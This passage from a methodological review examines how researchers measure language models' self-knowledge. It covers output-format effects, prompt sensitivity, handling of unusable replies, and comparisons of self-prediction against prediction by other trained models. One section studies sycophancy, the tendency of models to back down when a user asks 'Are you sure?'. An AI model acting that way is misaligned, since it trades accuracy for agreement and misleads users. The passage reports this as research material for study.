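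Hu and Frank measured the same abilities with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. To test grammar, for example, the more demanding method asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, while the other checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. To test reasoning, the more demanding method had the model produce an answer, while the other had it choose from a fixed set. The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This shrinkage was statistically significant in three of the four areas they tested. The exception was a set of trick problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the one model they tracked during training, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier.

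The river-or-stone task is demanding in this sense, so a ranking of models by score could partly reflect how well they handle odd instructions. A weak model might know its maker as well as a strong one does and still score lower. The told-fact correction helps if the weak model can follow the rule often enough for the division to work.

More recent work has found that the effect of output formats also depends on a model's ability. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard mathematics problems and required answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Claude Sonnet scored 88.7% in JSON and 89.3% when reasoning in ordinary text. The smaller Claude Haiku lost 36.2 points with JSON, largely because its replies reached the length limit before they were complete. Letting models reason freely before formatting the answer recovered most of the loss. *The Format Tax* (2026)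 compared ten models and found that structured output reduced the accuracy of most openly available models but had almost no effect on recent closed ones.

The way the tester enforces the format also affects scores. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by at most 5.7 points in either direction. Blocking any output that broke the format lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.3 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. In a self-knowledge test, blocking also makes failures harder to spot. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema". The scoring software finds no format error in the reply, so the tester may mistake trouble with the format for ignorance.

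Letting a struggling model write out its reasoning before the final word would help it, but would also change what the test measures, because the model could use the reasoning to work out its likely maker from clues. A tester who allows reasoning should also allow it on the told-fact and public-fact items.

### Wording and scoring

Small changes to a prompt can also affect scores. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separated the examples shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports drops of up to about 21% from changes that preserved a question's meaning.

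Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When another language model judged whether its replies were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between templates' rankings of four open models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92.

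This seems to conflict with Hu and Frank's case for using probabilities, but they tested models without instruction training, while Hua and colleagues tested chat models. A chat model may be able to answer correctly but begin its reply with something other than a bare option letter. A tester should therefore check that probabilities and written replies agree before relying on either.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation between templates. When people marked the replies, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12. Errors in different directions can cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions, but a paired test may have only a handful of items about the model's maker, so each item needs several wordings.

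Zeng and colleagues tested whether presentation affected scores on questions about a model's own behavior. They gave six leading models a plain-text version of the questions, a paraphrase and a version with different background information. The average score across five tasks stayed within 0.020 of the original 0.809. Scores changed more on one task, in which models had to pick which of three changes would most affect their answer. A paraphrase lowered the score on that task from 0.922 to 0.862.

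### Balancing the order of answers

Models may also favor whichever option comes first. Hu and Frank presented each pair of sentences in both orders and averaged the results, and Blandfort and Pawar swapped the options in their comparisons. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave models a rating scale twice, reversing the labels the second time while keeping the numbers in place.

In the maker example, the true maker should appear equally often in each half of the rule, and each word should be correct equally often in each position. A model that always picks the first word will then score 50%, so that habit alone can't produce a pass. The habit can still lower the score of a model that knows the answer. A model that knows its maker perfectly but picks the first option regardless in 40% of trials will score 80%. The told-fact item should show the same loss, so dividing by the told-fact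 score corrects the estimate.

### Replies that break the format

In *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes-or-no judgments, 7.09% of replies could not be scored because they contained no usable answer. The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which often began its replies with phrases such as "This depends on". Strong models can therefore fail a format because they qualify their answers. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), by contrast, missing answers were more common among smaller models.

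The easiest format to follow can vary by task. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model broke the format more often with codes than with written labels on one dataset (13.97% against 8.16%) and slightly less often on another (6.52% against 8.25%). A Qwen model almost never broke either format.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) dropped these replies, which left between 554 and 626 trials per model, while Zeng and colleagues gave them the worst possible score. Either choice can distort the told-fact calculation. For example, one hypothetical model knows its maker with probability 0.8 but breaks the format in 30% of trials at random. Another knows its maker with probability 0.6, always follows the rule when it has the fact, and writes "I'm not sure who made me" when it doesn't.

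| Treatment of unusable replies | Estimate for the first model (true value 0.8) | Estimate for the second model (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark them wrong | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Drop them | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Give half credit | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Half credit works in both cases because it treats an unusable reply as a guess between two words, which is what the calculation assumes. Dropping unusable replies is safe only if the model is equally likely to break the format whether or not it knows the answer. The second model breaks the format only when it doesn't know the answer, so dropping those replies makes it look perfect.

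When it is unclear why some replies are unusable, the tester can report a range. If 72 of 100 replies are usable and 54 of those are right, dropping the rest gives a score of 75%, but the true figure could be from 54% to 82%. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) asked once more after an unusable reply, recorded a second failure as missing, and checked whether its conclusion still held when each missing value was replaced with the least favorable one.

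Zeng and colleagues show how much format can matter. They trained three models to answer questions about their own behavior, with a bonus for replying in the required format. They scored each model by multiplying the share of usable replies by the quality of those replies, which let them divide the improvement between the two. If the usable share rises from 60% to 90% and the quality from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and only 0.075 of that 0.24 gain comes from better answers. In their experiment, better answers accounted for 88% of the gain for Qwen3-8B, 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B.

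If the models dropped for failing to keep to the format are mostly weak, the remaining models will be more alike in general capability, and any correlation between verbal and behavioral scores will apply only to models that follow instructions well. Zeng and colleagues kept models without instruction training in one comparison. These models scored far worse than their instruction-trained versions, but many of their replies were unusable, so the researchers took the result mainly as evidence that the test requires instruction-following and drew no firm conclusion about what those models know about themselves.

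## Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another trained model

Told-fact and public-fact items help a tester estimate how much a model knows about itself, but they can't show whether an outsider with the same evidence would know as much. Binder and colleagues introduced the now-standard test for this. They trained two models on examples of how one of them behaves, then compared how well each predicted that model's behavior on new questions.

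Under this definition, introspection yields only facts that a stronger model with the same training data couldn't report. The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't qualify, because many models could report it. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" may or may not qualify. If the model's training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from them. If it didn't, the statement could come from introspection.

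Training one large model on all of another's training data is rarely practical. Binder and colleagues instead trained the second model on examples of the first model's behavior and assumed that these were about as informative as the full data. The full data might reveal tendencies that the examples don't, so if the first model predicts its own behavior better than the second does, that is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the definition requires.

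### Questions about a hypothetical answer

Each question quotes a prompt and asks the model about the answer it would give. The prompt might be the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and the question might ask for the second character of the model's completion. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the model would continue a series with an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

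The questions ask for a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself by ignoring the word "suppose" and responding to the prompt. The models also had to reply without written reasoning, so they couldn't write out an answer first and then check it for the property.

Binder and colleagues ran each model on the prompts in separate conversations to record its behavior. They then trained it on about 30,000 examples from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, and tested it on six others, including story sentences, lists of animals and MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The properties it had to predict stayed the same. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of the next country it would name was tested on the second character of the next animal. This tests transfer to new prompts but not to new kinds of questions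 about itself.

Always guessing the most common answer gives a baseline that a model has to beat to show any knowledge of its behavior on particular prompts. Before training, the models scored about as well as this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but some of that gain may reflect better compliance, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction.

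### Why the other model learns from the target's behavior

Without training on Llama 70B's behavior, GPT-4o has little evidence about how Llama continues a list of animals. If Llama predicted itself better, that might only be because it had more evidence. Binder and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior as they used to train Llama. If Llama had a simple habit, such as repeating the last item in a list, both models could learn it.

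Training Llama to predict itself slightly changed its behavior. Binder and colleagues used the trained Llama's behavior both to train GPT-4o and to test the two predictors. GPT-4o therefore learned from the same version of Llama that it was tested on, while Llama had learned from its own behavior before the change. Any effect of this difference should have favored GPT-4o.

### The two-way comparison

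Binder and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions.

| Predictor | Llama 70B's behavior | GPT-4o's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| The other model | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Gap | 16.7 points | 12.8 points |

Results with only one of the two models as the target would be hard to interpret. Suppose neither model has any special advantage in predicting itself, but one is 10 points better at predicting anything. When the stronger model is the target, it will predict itself 10 points better than the weaker model predicts it, which looks like privileged access. When the weaker model is the target, it will predict itself 10 points worse than the stronger model predicts it, so the two gaps will average zero.

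The same cancellation works whenever the influences on accuracy simply add up. Suppose each score is the sum of the predictor's skill, the ease of predicting the target and, when a model predicts itself, a self-advantage. Both scores for Llama's behavior include how easy Llama is to predict, so that term disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

Gap for Llama = Llama's skill − GPT-4o's skill + self-advantage

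Gap for GPT-4o = GPT-4o's skill − Llama's skill + self-advantage

Adding the gaps cancels the skills and leaves twice the self-advantage, so the estimate is (16.7 + 12.8) / 2 = 14.75 points. If the two models have different self-advantages, this is their average.

Half the difference between the gaps, about 2 points, estimates how much more skilled Llama is as a predictor. It could also mean that Llama has the larger self-advantage, because the four scores can't separate the two. GPT-4o is the stronger model overall, so a difference in general ability can't explain why it lost.

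The averaging doesn't remove effects specific to a particular pairing of predictor and target. For example, a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and that resemblance could produce a gap without any special access. The averaging also fails to cancel predictor skill and target difficulty if the two don't simply add, as when a good predictor gains a lot on an easy target and nothing on a hard one.

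GPT-4 also predicted itself better than another model did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out an answer and extract a property from it in one step.

### Checks on the gap

When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples used to train GPT-4o to predict Llama, its accuracy leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. That is slightly above its score in the main comparison but still 13 points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the gap.

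Training might also have made the models' behavior more uniform and so easier to predict. Binder and colleagues resampled the test prompts so that answers were about equally varied before and after training, and the results held.

They then tested whether the models could predict the probabilities of their answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" in 70% of its answers, so a well-calibrated model should give "a" a probability of 70%. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these percentages. For second characters in the animal task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behavior. GPT-4o was trained on the same Llama behavior, and its error in predicting Llama was 21.3. Llama's advantage was much less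 clear for questions about ethical choices or about which of several options it would pick.

In the last check, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behavior after it had learned to predict its own behavior. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. GPT-4o had therefore not just memorized a description of its earlier behavior. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

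Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation, in which the model may internally work out the answer it would give and then extract the requested property. This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behavior, since the same weights produce both. It would not require the model to have a general picture of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly interprets the results as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but not that they are aware of their own processing.

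### Where the advantage disappears

Self-simulation should be hard when the answer is long, and the models did fail on such questions. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked whether they would write a positive movie review, what they would name the main character of a story, or how long their response would be. Because the models failed to predict themselves on these questions, there was no advantage over the other model's predictions to measure.

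The result was different for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. The models saw a question and an answer to it, then predicted whether the answer would change if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so both models had learned something about when Llama backs down, but Llama showed no advantage in predicting itself. Both figures are for predictions about Llama, so a small self-advantage could be hidden if GPT-4o is the better predictor overall.

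The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of situational awareness, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after self-prediction training and 0.49 after training on similar tasks that required no self-prediction. It did improve, from 0.26 to 0.41, at predicting its own next words, a task that closely resembles the training.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

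A model that could tell when its answers are wrong would be more useful to a developer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. Each model learned from about 10,000 graded answers.

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. A difference in skill produces this pattern in the two-way comparison, and Xiao and colleagues attribute it to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter. When the researchers hid the answer and asked only whether the model would get the question right, Qwen and Llama were about equally good at predicting either model. Llama scored 77.6% at predicting its own correctness, and Qwen scored 78.2% at predicting Llama's.

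Those two scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as either trained model. If neither predictor has learned to identify Llama's errors, their accuracies will be close whether or not Llama has a private signal. However, the conclusion has other support, since Xiao and colleagues saw similar patterns without training and in other model families.

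Another problem, raised in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), is that models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so an outside model can use signs of its own success to predict the target's. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of questions. A model that knew perfectly when it was right could then predict the other's correctness with 85% accuracy, without any information about the other. Any self-advantage would have to come from the remaining 15%, so a tester could look for it by scoring only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

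Much of what makes correctness predictable seems to be common to many models. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. On average, it predicted correctness 2.22 percentage points better than separate copies that were each trained on one model's answers.

### Two studies of changed prompts

Two studies of how changing a prompt affects a model's response reached opposite results, although both used the same two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

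Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions. They trained Qwen and Llama to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what it would become. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. For the simpler question of whether the answer would change, Qwen scored 87.0 and Llama 70.5 on a measure that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged answers.

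Before training, Qwen got both parts right only 8.9% of the time. It said in just 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half. As in Binder and colleagues' experiment, a self-advantage after training is no reason to trust what the untrained model says about itself.

Li and colleagues also asked about the models' internal processing. In one task, while Qwen completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", they replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome. Qwen correctly predicted the effect on itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama correctly predicted the effect on Qwen 54.1% of the time. They also tested predictions about Llama, and concluded that training a model to explain itself generally works better than training a different model to explain it.

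In another task, models received a pattern of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity and described what kind of text triggers it, such as the names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen's scored 70.3. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so a closely related model shared this advantage. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's activity, and 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a component to translate between the two. Being able to read the activity therefore mattered more than size, and models other than Llama-3.1-8B could do it too.

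*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied a much wider range of behavior. An AI investigator searched for unexpected responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

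The predictor saw the original conversation, including the response, and judged whether a given edit would change how often the behavior occurred. An edit counted as having an effect if it shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the shift was at most 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues left out the cases in between.

One study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict themselves and each other, using 23,944 examples about each target, and tested them on more than 1,300 new ones. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. All four trained predictors approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation, so any capable enough model could get most of what they learned by reading the text.

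Zeng and colleagues reached a similar view of the three models they trained. When they tested how the training transferred between models, they found no consistent sign of privileged access.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a self-advantage without training any of the models. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. Another model then predicted the first model's judgment on a similar case that differed in at most two details, both with and without the explanation.

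Their measure, like the normalized lift in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, is a share of the possible improvement, here in the predictor's accuracy. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11.0% and 36.5% of that improvement.

Explanations could help just because they are sensible, regardless of which model wrote them. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had made the same judgment but belonged to another family.

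| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference included zero. But the substitutes provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model.

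Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge, but their comparison gave the other model much less evidence than Binder and colleagues' did. The other model had not been trained on the target's behavior and was explaining its own judgment, which happened to match the target's. Suppose two models reach the same judgment about a patient, one relying mainly on age and the other on chest pain. If each describes its own reasoning accurately, each will explain itself better than the other model does, even if a third model trained on their past judgments could explain both just as well. A closer test would train the other model on the target's judgments before asking it for an explanation.

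Some models may also have used their written reasoning, which the other models couldn't see. The Gemma models produced no such reasoning and had the smallest advantage.

Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results from explanations of odd behavior in open-ended conversations. Untrained models' explanations didn't help others predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the contrast may come from the kind of task, since Mayne and colleagues used structured descriptions with a few clear factors.

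### Why the results disagree

The choice of models alone can't explain the split. Li and colleagues found a large advantage with the same two models that showed none in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. Binder and colleagues used Llama 70B and GPT-4o for both the short-answer questions, where Llama had a 16.7-point advantage, and sycophancy, where it had none.

Differences between the prediction tasks are a better explanation. Self-prediction had its largest advantage on questions that a model could settle by working out a short answer the other model had not seen.

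| Study | What the model predicts | Would a short, unseen answer settle it? | Target's accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of Llama 70B's answer | Yes | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | A property of GPT-4o's answer | Yes | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | Yes | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B backs down | No, the answer is already visible | 74.5% | 76.5% |
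| Xiao and colleagues | Whether Llama3-70B will be right | No, it also depends on the truth | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a response | No, the behavior is often part of a long response | About equal | About equal |

In the hint task, Qwen can work out which letter it would choose without the hint, much as it would when answering the question normally. Llama has to infer Qwen's choice from what it has learned about Qwen. In the sycophancy task, both models can already see the answer, so they only have to predict whether Llama will give in. Another model can learn that tendency from examples.

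This pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing a few studies that also differed in other ways. A tester could check it by varying the length of the answer while keeping the models and training fixed. If it is right, the self-advantage will be largest where it is least useful, because a developer who wants to know a model's next word can run the model.

Training may matter too. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain the effects of hints, using labels from its original behavior, and penalized it for drifting from that behavior on ordinary questions. Some drift occurred anyway, and where the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behavior 79% of the time. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behavior better. The effect persisted when all the labels described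 Llama-3.1-8B, though the match with Qwen's own behavior fell from 88% to 69%.

Guo and colleagues regard this as possibly stronger evidence of privileged access than outperforming another model, because nobody had trained Qwen on its new behavior. But the result came from tasks with one known cue and a narrow set of outcomes. When Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their broader task, it kept Qwen's behavior almost unchanged but didn't improve the model's predictions, so drift probably wasn't what limited their accuracy.

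They also offer an explanation based on training. Both models may have to learn the target's general habits before private information can help. Those habits are quick to learn in a narrow task, but 23,944 examples may not be enough to learn them across thousands of unrelated behaviors. Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage with about 30,000 examples, but theirs covered only a handful of simple properties, so dataset size alone can't explain the difference. If breadth is the obstacle, the target should start to outperform the other model as the training set grows.

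## Comparing models without extra training: similarity and shared judgments

A two-way comparison can't distinguish privileged access from the effects of a model's similarity to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) base an objection on this limitation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

Suppose a model has to guess how different models, including itself, would finish a sentence, and it always picks the ending to which it gives the highest probability. Its guesses will be right most often about itself, fairly often about a related model trained on similar text, and least often about a model from another company. Privileged access would show up only if the model's accuracy about itself were higher than its similarity to the models it predicts would explain. The best comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model.

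The objection applies to the self-advantage that Binder and colleagues found, because Llama 70B and GPT-4o are very different models. Training GPT-4o on Llama's behavior gave it evidence about Llama but didn't make it a near copy of Llama. In Li, Guo and colleagues' study of internal activity, the older Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's activity as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, as the objection predicts.

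### Grammar and word choice in 21 models

Song and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. They measured a model's preference directly by subtracting, for example, the log probability of "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" from that of the same sentence with "are". They also labeled the two sentences 1 and 2, asked the model which was better English, and took the difference between the log probabilities of the two replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences. In both methods, the sign of the difference shows which sentence the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly.

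The study used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without further training. The correlation between one model's prompted preferences and the other's direct preferences was calculated for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. Some of the OLMo models differed only in their random seed, which changed the order of the training data.

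To look for a self-advantage beyond resemblance, Song and colleagues fitted this regression, where A is the model that answers and B is the model whose probabilities they measured:

Correlation of A's answers with B's probabilities = constant + slope × similarity of A and B + adjustment for the kind of pair

Similarity here is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, so it doesn't depend on the prompts. A model paired with itself has an adjustment of zero. If models have privileged access, the adjustments for all other pairs should be negative, because one model's answers should fit another model less well than the similarity between the two models implies.

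The grammar experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs, and the main analysis covered the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance, both when prompted and when their preferences were measured directly. But a model's prompted and direct preferences were only weakly correlated (0.25 at most).

In the second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a text, such as "marriage" or "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh proposing. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia and recent news, where one word was clearly right. If a model picks the right word when asked and also gives it the higher probability, its answers will match its own probabilities, but they will also match those of every other competent model. The researchers therefore added 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 strings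 of random words, which had no correct answer that could lead all the models to agree.

| Kind of pair | Grammar | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | +0.004 | +0.012 | +0.013 | +0.012 | +0.020 |
| With and without instruction training | +0.020 | +0.007 | +0.006 | +0.015 | +0.002 |
| Same family | +0.052 | +0.048 | +0.055 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
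| Unrelated | +0.050 | +0.048 | +0.070 | +0.079 | +0.089 |

None of the adjustments is negative, and those for models of the same family and for unrelated models are significantly positive. If anything, models matched themselves less well than the regression predicted.

That last result should be interpreted cautiously because every model has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so the estimate for self pairs depends on the end of the regression line. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line could put the expected value for self pairs too high. The seed variants largely avoid this problem because they are nearly as similar to a model as it is to itself. When Song and colleagues analyzed the OLMo models separately, without the similarity term, a model's answers correlated with its own probabilities between 0.011 less and 0.008 more than with those of the other OLMo models, depending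 on the dataset, and none of these differences was significant.

In their later temperature study, Song and colleagues looked for a self-advantage in four closed models from OpenAI and Google. Each model judged whether its own sentences and the other models' sentences were generated at a high or low temperature. The models did no better on their own sentences than on the others', and no better than chance on either. This shows that they couldn't detect the temperature setting, but it provides little evidence about whether they have an advantage on questions they can answer.

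### Whether the prompts or the models explain the null result

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their language experiments might produce a positive result in a different setting, such as with larger closed models. They did test a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and found no significant self-advantage in a separate analysis of the largest models, so *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* isn't quite fair in describing their finding as a failure of some smaller models. But the seed variants, which provide the cleanest comparison, had only 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and no instruction training. Hu and Frank's work on task demands suggests that such models have particular trouble with questions about sentences.

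The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem, because only three of the eight grammar prompts asked what the model itself would write. The other five asked which sentence was grammatical, acceptable or better English, and a model could answer these correctly from its knowledge of English alone. Only two of the six word-choice prompts asked what the model would produce. The main analyses averaged over all the prompts, which would have diluted any self-advantage on the ones that asked about the model.

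The sentence probabilities may also be an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-trained models on emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a better answer than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator." Every model assigned the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose between the sentences, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better.

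Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasize words unless asked, so the probabilities of sentences with emphasized words are less informative. When he marked the emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or bold type, accuracy based on probabilities fell proportionally more than accuracy based on choosing. He suggests that the two methods may measure different abilities, loosely comparable to producing and understanding language. If so, a mismatch between them needn't mean a model has failed to report its own knowledge. The problem could be worst for nonsense and random words, which are also unlike anything a model would normally write.

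However, noise can't explain everything. In the full set of models, the prompted answers fitted similar models better than dissimilar ones on every dataset, so they contained information about individual models. Song and colleagues' experiments are therefore evidence against a large self-advantage in ordinary judgments about language, but weaker evidence against a small one, or one that appears only when a question is explicitly about the model.

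*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests instead that models are better at modeling themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions. If so, resemblance may be part of how self-prediction works. A model could answer questions about its behavior using the same concepts it uses to produce that behavior, and a seed variant would do nearly as well because it has learned nearly the same concepts. A developer without a near copy of a model might then still get the best forecast by asking the model itself.

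### Confidence and a shared sense of difficulty

If models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, a developer could send each question to the model most likely to get it right. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence indicates which questions that particular model can answer. They asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yes-or-no questions such as "Do you think you can answer this question correctly without any additional information?"

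The questions came from six benchmarks. Moran and Whiting removed the passages that contained the answers from SQuAD, which made it a test of general knowledge, and removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro, which made it harder. The others covered legal contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). On every benchmark except LegalBench, the researchers also told each model that it had solved a problem with help and asked whether it could have solved it without help.

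Comparing yes-or-no answers is difficult because some models answer "yes" much more readily than others. Suppose model A says it can answer 80 of 100 questions and model B says it can answer 30, all among those 80. The models could agree completely about which questions are harder and differ only in how hard a question has to be before they answer "no". Yet the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33.

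Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each model has an underlying confidence that varies continuously, follows a bell curve across questions, and produces a "yes" above some threshold. The method sets each threshold from the model's share of "yes" answers, then finds the correlation between the two models' confidences that would produce the observed number of shared "yes" answers. In the example, both models answer "yes" on 30 questions, the most possible, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1. If they shared only 24 "yes" answers, the number expected by chance (80% of 30), it would be 0.

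Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and looked for factors that could explain the pattern. A single factor accounted for 55% of the variation in underlying confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. They interpret this factor as a sense of difficulty that the models share. The evidence is weaker on LegalBench, where the two largest factors accounted for 36% and 31%. On mathematics and programming, the data violated the assumption that confidence follows a bell curve, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors only as exploratory.

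The models' shared judgments of difficulty were also a limited guide to which questions they could answer correctly. Moran and Whiting scored each SQuAD question on the main confidence factor and on a similar factor for correct answers. The two scores correlated at 0.59 across all questions, but at only 0.23 after the researchers removed questions that nearly all or nearly none of the models answered correctly or were confident about.

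### Whether differences in confidence match differences in performance

Pairwise calibration tests for more specific knowledge. It asks whether, when one model is confident about a question and another isn't, the confident one is more likely to be right. In this example, A and B answer four questions:

| Question | Who is confident | Who is right | Confidence, A minus B | Performance, A minus B |
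|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only A | Only A | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Only B | Only B | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Both | Both | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Only A | Only B | +1 | −1 |

The measure, Kendall's tau, is based on whether, for each pair of questions, the one with the higher confidence difference also has the higher performance difference. It ranges from −1 to 1, with a correction for ties. For the first three questions it is 1. Adding the fourth, where the more confident model fails and the other succeeds, lowers it to 0.4.

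Across all pairs of models, the average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are tiny, though larger than chance would produce. To estimate the values for models with unrelated strengths, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence on each question paired with its result. The shuffled data gave significantly higher values than the real data, except on MATH. The models' confidence therefore mainly indicated which questions were easy or hard for all of them.

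Differences in overall accuracy seem to explain most of the remaining effect. Suppose a strong and a weak model rank questions by difficulty in the same way, but the strong one stays confident on harder questions. On questions of middling difficulty, the strong model will often be confident and right while the weak one is neither. Pairwise calibration will then be positive, even though each model's confidence reflects only this shared ranking and its own general capability. When Moran and Whiting limited the analysis to models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

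A model that knows its overall accuracy still has a form of self-knowledge, but this would not help a developer choose between two equally accurate models. The models were also not very good at judging their overall accuracy, since those that answered "yes" more often were not reliably more accurate.

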